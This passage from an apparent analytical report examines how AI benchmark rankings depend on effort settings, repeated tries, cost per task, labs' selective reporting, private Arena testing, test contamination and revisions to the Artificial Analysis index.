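Another method is to use a checker, such as a set of software tests or a second model, that accepts or rejects each try. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer, but also accepts a wrong one with probability f, and the system submits one of the accepted answers at random. The checker then accepts any given try with probability a = p + (1 − p)f, and the system is right with probability

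$$
\frac{p}{a}\left[1-(1-a)^k\right]
$$

The part in brackets is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer, and p/a is the share of accepted answers that are right. More tries bring the part in brackets closer to 1 but leave p/a unchanged. If p is 30% and f is 20%, the score cannot exceed 68%.

Tasks also differ in difficulty. A model that averages 30% might solve half of the tasks 60% of the time and never solve the other half, however many tries it gets.

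| Tries | At least one right, all tasks equally hard | Right after an imperfect checker | At least one right, half the tasks impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 47% | 42% |
| 5 | 83% | 64% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 68% | 50% |

On longer tasks, models work in turns. In each turn the model runs a command or opens a file, reads the result and decides what to do next. More turns give it more chances to test its work and fix mistakes. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 on AA-Briefcase, its test of long business projects. The model averaged 76 turns per task at high effort, 91 at xhigh, the next setting up, and 103 at max.

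Later turns in a task are more expensive because the model usually has to reread everything before them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, a task cost $14.26 on xhigh and $17.79 on max. The task cost 25% more on max and took 13% more turns.

Too few turns may also hurt a score. Artificial Analysis reports that on GDPval-AA, a test of tasks from 44 occupations, GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task and was rated about 45 points lower than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which took 45 turns. Astra did better than Sol on most other tests. The models also differ in other ways, so taking fewer turns may not be the cause of Astra's lower rating.

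### How quickly scores rise

Scores often rise by a similar number of points each time the number of tokens doubles. This is what would happen if some tasks needed a thousand tokens, about as many needed two thousand, about as many again needed four thousand, and so on. If a doubling adds b points, closing a gap of D points requires multiplying the tokens by

$$
2^{D/b}
$$

Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58 at its lowest setting and 66 at its highest on the version of the Artificial Analysis index in use when it came out. Artificial Analysis reported that the model's output on the whole index rose from 13.1 million tokens to 143.7 million between those settings. That is about three and a half doublings, with an average gain of 2.3 points per doubling. At this rate, a model five points behind would need about 4.5 times as many tokens to catch up (2^(5/2.3)).

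The rate usually falls as effort rises. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for all five of that model's settings on version 5 of the index:

| Effort setting | Score | Output tokens, whole index | Minutes per task | Points gained per doubling of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 | – |
| Medium (default) | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 | 11 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 | 6 |
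| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 | 0 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 | 2.7 |

In late October, Astra on its max setting was one point behind Claude Opus 5.5. Between the high and max settings, Astra's score had risen about 1.8 points with each doubling of tokens. If that rate continued, Astra would need about 1.5 times as many tokens (2^(1/1.8)) to match Opus 5.5. It would need about 22 times as many (2^(8/1.8)) to gain eight points and reach 65, which Claude Fable 5.2 scored in November.

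These estimates are rough because the published scores are whole numbers. Astra's true gain between high and max could be from one to three points. One more point would then take between 1.3 and 2.1 times the tokens, and eight more would take between 7 and 400 times. Even a sevenfold increase is large, and that figure assumes the curve flattens no further.

Extra effort doesn't always raise a score. On version 5 of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* reports scores of 38, 43, 47 and 50 for the four lower effort settings and 49 for max. The one-point drop may be due to chance, but these results give customers no reason to pay for max.

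### From o3 to "max"

In December 2024, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests reasoning with colored-grid puzzles, tried OpenAI's new o3 model on its ARC-AGI-1 test. The model scored 75.7% with six tries per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 tries, which took about 172 times as much computation. That increase is about 7.4 doublings, so each doubling of computation added only about 1.6 points on average.

OpenAI never released that system to ordinary customers. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version, which scored about 53% on the same puzzles at medium effort. Someone who judged the released product by the December score would have overestimated it by more than 30 points.

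Labs continued to use repeated tries for some announcements. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had beaten everyone who had ever taken its two-hour engineering exam for job candidates. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, a news article about the model, explains that this result used "parallel test-time compute" (running several attempts at once) with up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning.

The main change since o3 is that customers can buy the setting behind most headline scores. By September 2026, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each had five settings, from low to max. A max score therefore describes a real product, but it may not be the one most people use. Astra's default is medium, so a developer who never changes the setting gets a model that scores 52 on version 5, not 57.

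Extra effort also raises scores less on tests where models already score near the maximum. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both high and max effort. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, going from high to max raised the score from 88.3% to 90.4%.

### Which setting each ranking counts

Artificial Analysis lists each effort setting separately, but in its announcements it usually compares models at the top setting. In November it wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had overtaken Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 "at their top effort settings". Labs name their settings differently. In the October results, Artificial Analysis compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on max with Google's Gemini 4 Argon on high.

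Most tests on the index count only first attempts, so a lab can't raise its score by submitting many answers. But the rules often let a model work at length on that attempt. Artificial Analysis allows each reasoning model as many output tokens as its developer says it can produce. AA-Briefcase permits 500 turns per task, about five times as many as Opus 5 used on its max setting. AutomationBench-AA, which simulates office software, stops a model after 50 turns.

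Mordi, a writer for the news site AIgazine, reports that Epoch AI used to score different configurations of a model separately on the ECI but now uses the model's best result across all settings. The change prevents one model from appearing several times, but the index doesn't show how much computation each result took. GPT-6 Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 therefore reflects each model's best result, without holding computation equal.

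Taking the best result also slightly favors models that Epoch AI has tested in more settings, because the highest of several noisy results tends to be too high by chance. If five settings were equally good and each result had an independent random error of about one point, the best of the five would be too high by 1.2 points on average.

ARC Prize publishes a separate score for each effort setting, so readers can see how effort changes the result. But it can't always test every setting before a launch. Opus 5 took first place on ARC-AGI-3 with 30.2% at the high setting, but there was too little time to test it at max, so this score could understate what the model can do.

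### The tie at 53

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were both on max when they tied in September 2026 on the newly revised index from Artificial Analysis:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 53 | 53 |
| Output tokens per task | 27,000 | 78,000 |
| Cost per task | $3.26 | $7.63 |
| Turns per GDPval-AA task | 24 | 60 |

Fable 5.1 used 2.9 times as many output tokens as Astra and cost 2.3 times as much. Both models had the same list prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, output accounted for about $1.35 of Astra's cost and $3.90 of Fable's, and input accounted for most of the rest.

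Much of the input is text the model processed in earlier turns. Labs store it and charge less to reuse it. OpenAI charged $1 per million of these cached tokens for Astra, and Anthropic charged 25 cents for Fable 5.1. This discount helps explain why costs differed less than token counts did.

Anthropic's models haven't always used more tokens than OpenAI's. In February 2026, The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6 took first place on the index using 58 million output tokens, compared with 130 million for GPT-5.2. Running the index still cost slightly more with Opus 4.6 ($2,486) than with GPT-5.2 ($2,304), because Anthropic charged more per token.

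By November, Anthropic was ahead again, with a model that used far more computation. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 at its max setting, taking 44.1 minutes and costing $26.54 per task. It was the most expensive of 73 models. GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on nearly the same version of the index, taking 19.2 minutes and costing $6.24 per task.

Fable 5.2 produced 275 million output tokens over the whole index, five times as many as Astra. Across about 6,250 attempts, that is a simple average of 44,000 tokens per attempt. The published cost per task, however, is a weighted average in which long tasks count for much more, and the roughly 4,000 attempts that are single questions carry only a quarter of the weight. Tokens per task can be estimated on the same basis from the time per task. Fable 5.2 took 44.1 minutes per task at 103 tokens a second, which is enough for about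 270,000 tokens. The same calculation gives about 52,000 for Astra. Both estimates assume that the models spent nearly all of the time producing tokens.

The November costs are not comparable with the September ones because newer versions of the index contain longer tasks. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* gave a cost of $1.67 per task on an earlier version. The cost rose to $3.26 on the September version and $6.24 on version 5, although neither the setting nor the price per token had changed. A rise in cost per task from one version to the next therefore doesn't mean that a model has become less efficient.

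### Do labs adjust effort to match a rival?

Labs choose how high their models' effort settings go, and they could make that choice with a benchmark score in mind. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 for Anthropic before its release, so Anthropic could have known the score before it launched the model. Labs also like to report results at the highest effort. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* uses the highest available effort for every model, including those from rival labs.

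A lab may set its top effort level to reach a particular rival's score, but this is only an inference, based on the fact that the last few points take a lot of computation and matter most in rankings. Going from xhigh to max gained Astra two points, with 68% more tokens and twice the waiting time. That moved it from level with GPT-6.1 Sol to within a point of first place on version 5.

The tie in September is weak evidence against the idea. If OpenAI had let Astra use as many tokens as Fable 5.1, Astra's token use would have doubled one and a half more times. At 1.8 points per doubling, Astra would have gained almost three points and been alone in first place. OpenAI either chose not to use the extra computation or knew that it would add fewer points than this.

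Anthropic would have taken first place even without the max setting. When Fable 5.1 came out, it scored 65 on xhigh at $2.72 per task and 66 on max at $3.76. The best model from another lab scored 61.

Another, simpler explanation for high settings is that some customers want them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends the model for difficult, complex or long tasks and expects it to be no better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most others. The French technology news site LeMagIT, in *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026), finds the model worthwhile only at high effort and less efficient at medium and low. If so, people who choose Fable 5.2 have good reason to turn the effort up, and a task that costs $26.54 is cheap if it replaces a day of a professional's time.

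Labs also compete to use less computation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results "with fewer output tokens". GPT-6 Astra had already scored six points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol while using fewer tokens per task, so extra tokens can't explain that improvement.

Extra output tokens may explain part of some other gains. Fable 5.1 scored four points more than Fable 5 and used about 1.7 times as many output tokens. At 2.3 points per doubling of tokens, the extra tokens would account for 1.8 points, or nearly half of the gain. So when a new release catches up with a rival, part of its gain can come from more computation per answer rather than from a better model.

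### Comparing models at equal cost

It is fairer to compare models on the same budget. An evaluator runs every model at several effort settings, plots the scores against the cost per task, and finds the best score available at each price. Artificial Analysis shows these scores as a line, called the Pareto frontier, through the models that no cheaper model matches or beats.

The September tie disappears at equal cost. Astra scored 53 at $3.26 per task. Fable 5.1 cost $2.37 per task on low, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*, so $3.26 would have paid for only a little more than its lowest setting. Fable 5.1 scored eight points lower on low than on max in an earlier version of the index, and eleven points lower in version 5. If the difference between low and max was ten points in September, and each doubling of cost added the same number of points, Fable 5.1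 would have scored about 46 at $3.26. It might have scored two or three points more if most of the gain came at the lower settings, as it did for Astra, but OpenAI would still have led by at least four points.

Fable 5.1's cheapest setting cost $2.37 per task, while Astra on low cost 82 cents. Three weeks later the price gap was even larger. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Sol a score one point below the two leaders at 72 cents per task, less than a tenth of what Fable 5.1 cost.

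The two models also tied at 62 on Artificial Analysis's separate index of coding agents, where Astra cost $7.09 per task and Fable 5.1 about $12. Astra was cheaper on both indexes, but its cost advantage was smaller for coding.

On version 5, Fable 5.1 no longer tied with Astra, even at its best setting. The Astra costs below come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. The GPT-6.2 Sol cost is an estimate based on Artificial Analysis' figure of about 15% of Astra's cost.

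| Model and setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol, top setting | 57 | About $0.94 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 43 | $1.42 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, low | 38 | $4.47 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 57 | $6.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, xhigh | 50 | $10.85 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 65 | $26.54 |

In November, which lab was ahead depended on the customer's budget. OpenAI's models made up most of the cost frontier, and Anthropic's and Meta's made up the rest. A customer with a dollar to spend per task would have preferred OpenAI. But OpenAI's best score was 62, so a customer who needed the highest score had to buy Fable 5.2, which cost about 28 times as much per task as GPT-6.2 Sol.

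Cost can also separate two models from the same lab that have similar scores. On CursorBench, a coding test by the software company Cursor, Claude Fable 5 on max scored 70.5% and Claude Opus 5 scored 70%. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* puts the cost per task at $17.32 for Fable 5 and $8.23 for Opus 5, so Fable 5 cost more than twice as much for an extra half point.

Cheap models from labs further back do much better when scores are compared with cost. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro at 44 and GPT-5.5 at 55, both at their top settings. DeepSeek cost 4 cents per task and GPT-5.5 cost 99 cents, about 25 times as much. Part of that price difference exists because any company can host an open-weight model, which limits what DeepSeek can charge.

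Price is an imperfect measure of computation. Anthropic cut the price of cached input by 75% when it released Fable 5.1, which saved about $1.40 per task without changing how much computation the model did. It also sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that costs twice as much and gives answers sooner without improving them. Counting tokens avoids these problems, but a large model does more computation per token than a small one, and labs rarely reveal how large their models are. For customers, cost is usually the right basis for comparison. For judging whose research is ahead, the whole curve of scores against costs is better, because a lab with a better model should be able to get the same score with less computation, or a higher score with the same amount.

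## How do selective reporting and training for the test affect the ranking?

Selective reporting and training for the test can raise a lab's score by several points without a matching rise in general ability, which is enough to reorder labs that are only a few points apart. But these practices usually make a follower look closer to the leader only if the follower gains more from them. Open-weight developers probably gain more than closed labs, although the evidence is mixed. Among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the practices seem to add noise to the ranking rather than keep the scores close.

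### Publishing the best of many variants

Before a launch, a lab often has several versions of its new model, trained in slightly different ways. If it tests them all and publishes only the highest score, luck inflates the result, as it does when an index counts only a model's best effort setting. Suppose n versions are equally good and each score has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. On average, the best score exceeds the true value by

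$$
\sigma \cdot E\big[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_n)\big]
$$

where each Z is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For ten versions, the expected maximum is 1.54. With an error of 10 points, the best of ten equal versions therefore looks about 15 points better than it is.

| Versions tested | Apparent gain | Gain left after an equal number of fresh votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
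| 5 | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 11.2 |

The table's last column applies to rankings that keep collecting votes, as Arena does. Votes cast after the lab has made its choice don't have this bias, so they dilute the lucky earlier votes. Arena's published margins are about two standard errors, so a model listed at ±10 has a standard error of about 5 points, and its gains would be half those in the table.

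When two equally good labs both report selectively, their published scores can end up closer together. If each lab publishes a single score with an error of 10 points, the scores will differ by 11 points on average by chance. If each publishes the best of ten scores, the average difference falls to less than 7 points, because the highest of ten scores varies less than a single score.

### Private testing on the Arena

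*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, found that several labs privately tested many versions of their models on the Arena. It used data on two million votes, 243 models and 42 providers. Eight of its thirteen authors worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the Arena.

Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, and another 16 from Meta on the image leaderboard. They found none from academic labs. Labs did not have to publish the scores of versions they chose not to release.

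Private testing may also explain why first place has sometimes changed so quickly. A Google model took the lead on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model passed it on 20 November, and another Google model took the lead a day later. *The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that Google is unlikely to have topped the board twice in a week without testing several versions at once. If so, these changes are weak evidence of how fast research is advancing.

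To measure the benefit, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between those.

Arena replied that the difference between the identical copies was ordinary noise, since their margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but a lab that can choose to publish the higher-scoring copy benefits from this noise. The 38-point gap between the two different versions is harder to explain by chance, although the margins there were wide too.

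The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports simulated gains of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena objected that the researchers had simply picked how much the simulated variants differed. By Arena's own analysis, testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain disappears as new votes come in.

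Arena's estimate is plausible if the variants are equally good. Arena listed one leading model at ±10 points after 4,273 votes, which implies a standard error of about 6 points at 3,000 votes. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good variants would therefore score about 14 points too high. An error of that size could still temporarily change the order of the top labs, since the first two were only 8 points apart in March 2026.

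If the variants really differ, the best one keeps most of its advantage no matter how many people vote. Arena considers this a benefit because the site helps labs find their best models. But the chosen model is the one Arena's visitors like best, and it may be no better than the other variants at anything else.

Arena also denied favoring large labs. It said any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, it had published its testing policy in March 2024, and it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. For labs that tested more than ten models in parallel, it promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

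Private testing probably helped large labs stay close to one another while putting small labs at a disadvantage. It did not clearly favor followers over leaders. Meta, which used it most, was a follower, but Google, which also used it, was at or near the top of the Arena.

### Training on Arena data

Labs can also learn from the prompts that Arena's visitors type. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all votes, compared with at most 3.3% for any model from the startup Reka.

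Arena put the share of open models at 40.9%, close to the study's total of 38.6%. Arena accused the researchers of counting only 8.8%, but the study lists fully open-source models, at 8.9%, separately from open-weight ones, and its total includes both groups.

Old Arena prompts are useful for training because visitors submit some of them again. In the study's sample, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To see how much Arena data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of Arena data in their training mix. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge.

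| Arena data in the mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, a gain of about 205 points under the chess formula, while general knowledge slipped slightly. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters, so the result does not show what would happen on the live site. A frontier lab would probably gain much less anyway, because three quarters of the 205 points came from the first 30% of Arena data, and a company with hundreds of millions of users already has plenty of similar conversations.

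### Llama 4

Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. In a post that Willison reproduced, it advertised an Arena rating of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version". That rating put Meta second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to a Verge article in the AI Incident Database. But Meta released a different version for people to download.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the experimental model to please human voters. LMArena then changed its policies and added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). The Decoder warned that many models were only marginally apart, so a drop of 30 places makes the difference look larger than it was.

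Rumors also spread that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, called this "simply not true", according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*. Nine months later Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Both men could be right, since a lab can pick a different model for each test without training any of them on the test questions.

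Llama 4 is the clearest case of selective reporting making a lab that was behind look level with the leaders. Meta appeared to be in second place on the Arena while its Maverick model was 11 points behind the leader on the ECI. That impression lasted about a week, because anyone could download the released model and test it.

### Choosing which results to report

Reporting the best-scoring model variant on each test raises a lab's average score. If a lab has three equally good variants whose scores vary independently by about 3 points from test to test, this adds about 2.5 points.

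A lab can also leave out the tests on which its model did badly. Suppose Alder's and Birch's models are equally good overall across 20 tests, and each leads on about ten of them by an average of 4 points. If each lab publishes only the tests on which it leads, both can announce a four-point average lead. Similarly, a lab can choose an effort setting or a set of tools that favors its model.

Outside evaluators prevent most selective reporting by running a fixed list of tests on every model. It can still affect the ECI somewhat, because Epoch AI takes some scores on older benchmarks from the developers' own reports. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may have picked these scores to flatter their models, and limits the problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards that publish every result.

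*How far behind are open models* (2026), an analysis by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, includes an audit by Claude Opus 4.7 of where scores on 17 well-known benchmarks come from. Only six of the benchmarks had a single independent evaluator that ran every model under comparable conditions. About 70% of the scores on GSM8K, an old test of school mathematics, came from the models' developers.

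### What went wrong with SWE-bench Verified

Training on test questions, known as contamination, can happen by accident. SWE-bench Verified uses 500 real bugs from 12 open-source projects, and labs train their models on public code that includes the fixes. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create the test, stopped reporting scores on it.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many of the automatic checks are faulty. OpenAI had experienced engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve reliably, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some checks, for example, required a function name that the task description never mentioned.

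The second reason is contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models over up to 15 turns per problem to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced fixes or task descriptions for at least some problems. Gemini reproduced one fix, including the line numbers, after a prompt that contained little more than the problem's ID.

The two faults make each other worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a check that would reject any other correct solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If it solved all of them from memory, memorization would account for 6.2 percentage points of its score.

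The faulty checks alone can also produce a tie. The 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test. Even a perfect programmer would therefore score only about 84% without memorized answers or lucky guesses, and the top score had already reached 80.9%. Models of quite different ability would get similar scores just below that limit.

OpenAI found that all three leading labs' models had seen some of the answers. It did not publish how many problems each model had memorized, so it is unclear which lab gained most. If all three gained equally, contamination raised their scores without changing the gaps between them.

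OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after finding much less contamination in it. But the top score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew its recommendation. Some of the broken tasks are too easy rather than too hard, so the test has no clear ceiling.

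### Comparing public and private questions

Evaluators can look for contamination by publishing half of a test and keeping the other half private. A model trained on the published questions should score higher on them than on the private ones. Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 20 models in *MCP-Atlas*, a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in which a model must find and use the right software tools. They divided the tasks at random into a public half and a private half.

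| Developer | Public score minus private score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | +8.4 |
| Google | +5.2 |
| Anthropic | +4.8 |
| Open-source developers | +3.8 |

OpenAI appears to have gained most from the public questions and open-source developers least, but the public half may be easier. A random split would fairly often produce a difference of about 3 points in either direction for a model that passes about 70% of the tasks, and it would shift most models the same way. In that case, only the differences between developers could be evidence of contamination.

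Even the OpenAI models' gaps, which ranged from 7.0 to 9.6 points, may have a cause other than contamination. One of those models, o3 Pro, came out months before the tasks did, so it can't have trained on them, yet its gap was about as large as those of its successors. Models from one lab tend to have similar strengths, so the public half may happen to contain more of the tasks that suit OpenAI's models. Bandi and colleagues treat the gaps as a reason for further checks, not as evidence of contamination.

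*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) provides a cleaner baseline. This Meta benchmark has 615 public and 205 private problems. Experts wrote all of them from scratch, and Meta kept every problem private until it had tested 22 models. The models' ability scores on the two sets had a correlation of about 0.97, so the sets rank models almost identically when no lab has seen the questions. If a lab's later models do much better on the public problems than on the private ones, exposure to the public problems will be the likely explanation. Small effects will be hard to detect, because a score based on only the 205 private problems has about twice the margin of error of one based on all 820.

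### Do open-weight developers gain more?

Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers tune their models harder for public benchmarks. The best evidence for this comes from *How far behind are open models*, which compares nine public benchmarks with eight private ones. For each benchmark, the analysis sets score thresholds, usually five points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, DeepSeek-R1 crossed several thresholds 4.3 months after o1-preview.

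In the analysis of about 110 such measurements, open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. At 14 ECI points a year, the extra four months equal almost five points. Epoch AI's stricter estimate of six months falls between the midpoints of the two ranges, as expected for an index that includes both kinds of benchmark.

Open-weight models may also do worse on the private benchmarks for reasons unrelated to contamination. These benchmarks are separate tests rather than held-out parts of the public ones, and they include all three tests that the analysis classes as reasoning. Some evaluators keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which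 could exaggerate the closed labs' lead.

Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, presumes that leading Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks because they want to appear right behind the American ones. But it also says that explaining their high scores by overfitting alone is naive, because the models are strong. The *MCP-Atlas* results do not support the suspicion of overfitting. Open-source models had the smallest average gain on public tasks over private ones, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did slightly better on the private tasks. However, the comparison included only three open-source models.

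It is therefore fairly clear that open-weight models lag further behind on the private benchmarks than on the public ones. Training for the public benchmarks may be the reason, but that is much less certain. Four months should be treated as an upper limit on how much closer such training makes open-weight models look. The real effect is probably smaller, because the choice of tests and the hosting problems must account for some of the difference.

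## How far does a tie depend on which tests are averaged?

Whether two leading models are tied depends heavily on which tests are averaged. In September and October 2026, changes to the Artificial Analysis index turned Claude Fable 5.1's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra into a seven-point deficit, although neither model had changed. That twelve-point swing is more than twice as large as any lead Anthropic held over OpenAI on the index between June and November. Even when two models have the same average, one can be well ahead in mathematics and the other in software.

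### Two revisions in one week

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Artificial Analysis scored it 61 on its index, five points below Fable 5.1. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* repeats the firm's launch-day verdict that Astra performed about as well as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis revised the index the next day and again by 9 September, then moved to version 5 in late October.

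| Index version | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1's lead over Astra | Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1, 3 September | 66 | 61 | 5 | 0 |
| 4.2, 4 September | 57 | 55 | 2 | 4 |
| 4.3, by 9 September | 53 | 53 | 0 | 6 |
| 5, from 27 October | 50 | 57 | −7 | – |

In the last column, OpenAI's new model scores no better than its old one, then four points better, then six, all on the same index within a week.

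Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and added two tests of office work. In AA-Briefcase, a model works through projects that would take a person several weeks and come with thousands of files. In GDP.pdf, it answers questions about 100 professional documents with 4,592 pages between them, and gets credit only if its answer meets every one of the experts' criteria. Version 4.3 replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, and 𝜏³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 business workflows from the software company Zapier. Artificial Analysis gives these weights for version 4.3:

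| Test | Weight | What changed that week |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | New in 4.2 |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | – |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | New in 4.2 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 10% | Rating scale reset in 4.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Replaced version 2.1 in 4.3 |
| SciCode | 10% | Grading fixed in 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | – |
| CritPt | 10% | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Replaced 𝜏³-Banking in 4.3 |
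| AA-LCR v1.1 | 5% | Answer key corrected in 4.2 |

Tests with private questions or answers made up 20% of version 4.1, 40% of version 4.2 and 45% of version 4.3. AA-Briefcase accounts for 15 of the 20 points added in version 4.2, and the other five came from giving more weight to AA-Omniscience and CritPt, which were already in the index. Meanwhile, the weight on the older public tests fell from 80% to 50%.

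### How much each change moved the gap

The gap between two models on a weighted average is the weighted average of their gaps on the individual tests:

$$
\text{gap} = \sum_i w_i\,(F_i - A_i)
$$

where w_i is the weight of test i, and F_i and A_i are the scores of Fable 5.1 and Astra. A new test narrows the gap if the leader does less well on it, relative to its rival, than on the tests it displaces.

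In version 4.2, the two new tests made up a quarter of the weight. If Fable 5.1 had kept its average lead of five points on the other tests, those tests would have contributed 3.75 points to its overall lead. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported GDP.pdf scores of 33.2% for Astra and 26.2% for Fable 5.1, which reduces the overall lead by 0.7 points. Fable 5.1 was ahead on AA-Briefcase, which increases it somewhat. The overall lead should therefore have been at least three points, but it was two.

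The missing point must come from the new weights on older tests, the changes to grading, or rounding. Dropping GPQA Diamond probably doesn't explain it. The leading models all score about the same on a saturated test, so removing such a test should widen the average gap.

The effect of Terminal-Bench is clearer for version 4.3. Astra scored 59.1% on the test's new version and Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%, which added 0.7 index points to Astra's score relative to Fable 5.1's. On AutomationBench-AA, Astra completed 41.6% of the workflows without errors or broken rules, against 32.1% for Fable 5.1. The index uses a different score, which gives credit for partly finished workflows. If the gap on that score was about as large, it added another half point for Astra.

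The two new tests shifted the average by about 1.2 points in Astra's favor. Fable 5.1's lead over Astra shrank by two points, so the swap explains the whole change if Fable 5.1 had been about five points ahead on the removed tests. Astra's six-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol depends even more on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Astra scored 19.2 percentage points higher. That difference accounts for 1.9 points of the lead.

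The tie at 53 therefore depended heavily on the weights. If Artificial Analysis had given Terminal-Bench 4.0 a weight of 20% and reduced the other weights in proportion, Astra would have led by about 0.8 points. If it had left the test out, Fable 5.1 would have led by about the same amount.

Some of the tests are themselves averages. AA-Briefcase combines a checklist with ratings for the quality of a model's analysis and presentation. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra scored about 90 rating points higher than Sol overall, but Sol still led every model on presentation. A firm that needs polished documents might reasonably have kept Sol, the older model.

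### Why the firm changed the tests, and the objection to its timing

Artificial Analysis said it made the changes because GPQA Diamond had become saturated, the new tests were closer to real work, and private tests are harder for labs to game. It had launched version 4 in January and had been building parts of version 5 for months. The firm said it had held back updates to keep the index stable during the summer's launches, but that models were now improving too fast to wait.

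The index rated Astra and Sol level, though most users thought Astra was clearly better. Online commenters objected that the firm changed the index one day after this awkward result. Fixing a test that gives a wrong answer is normal in research, but if an evaluator looks for faults only when it dislikes a result, the ranking will drift toward what people already believe. One commenter suggested that the firm update its index on a fixed schedule.

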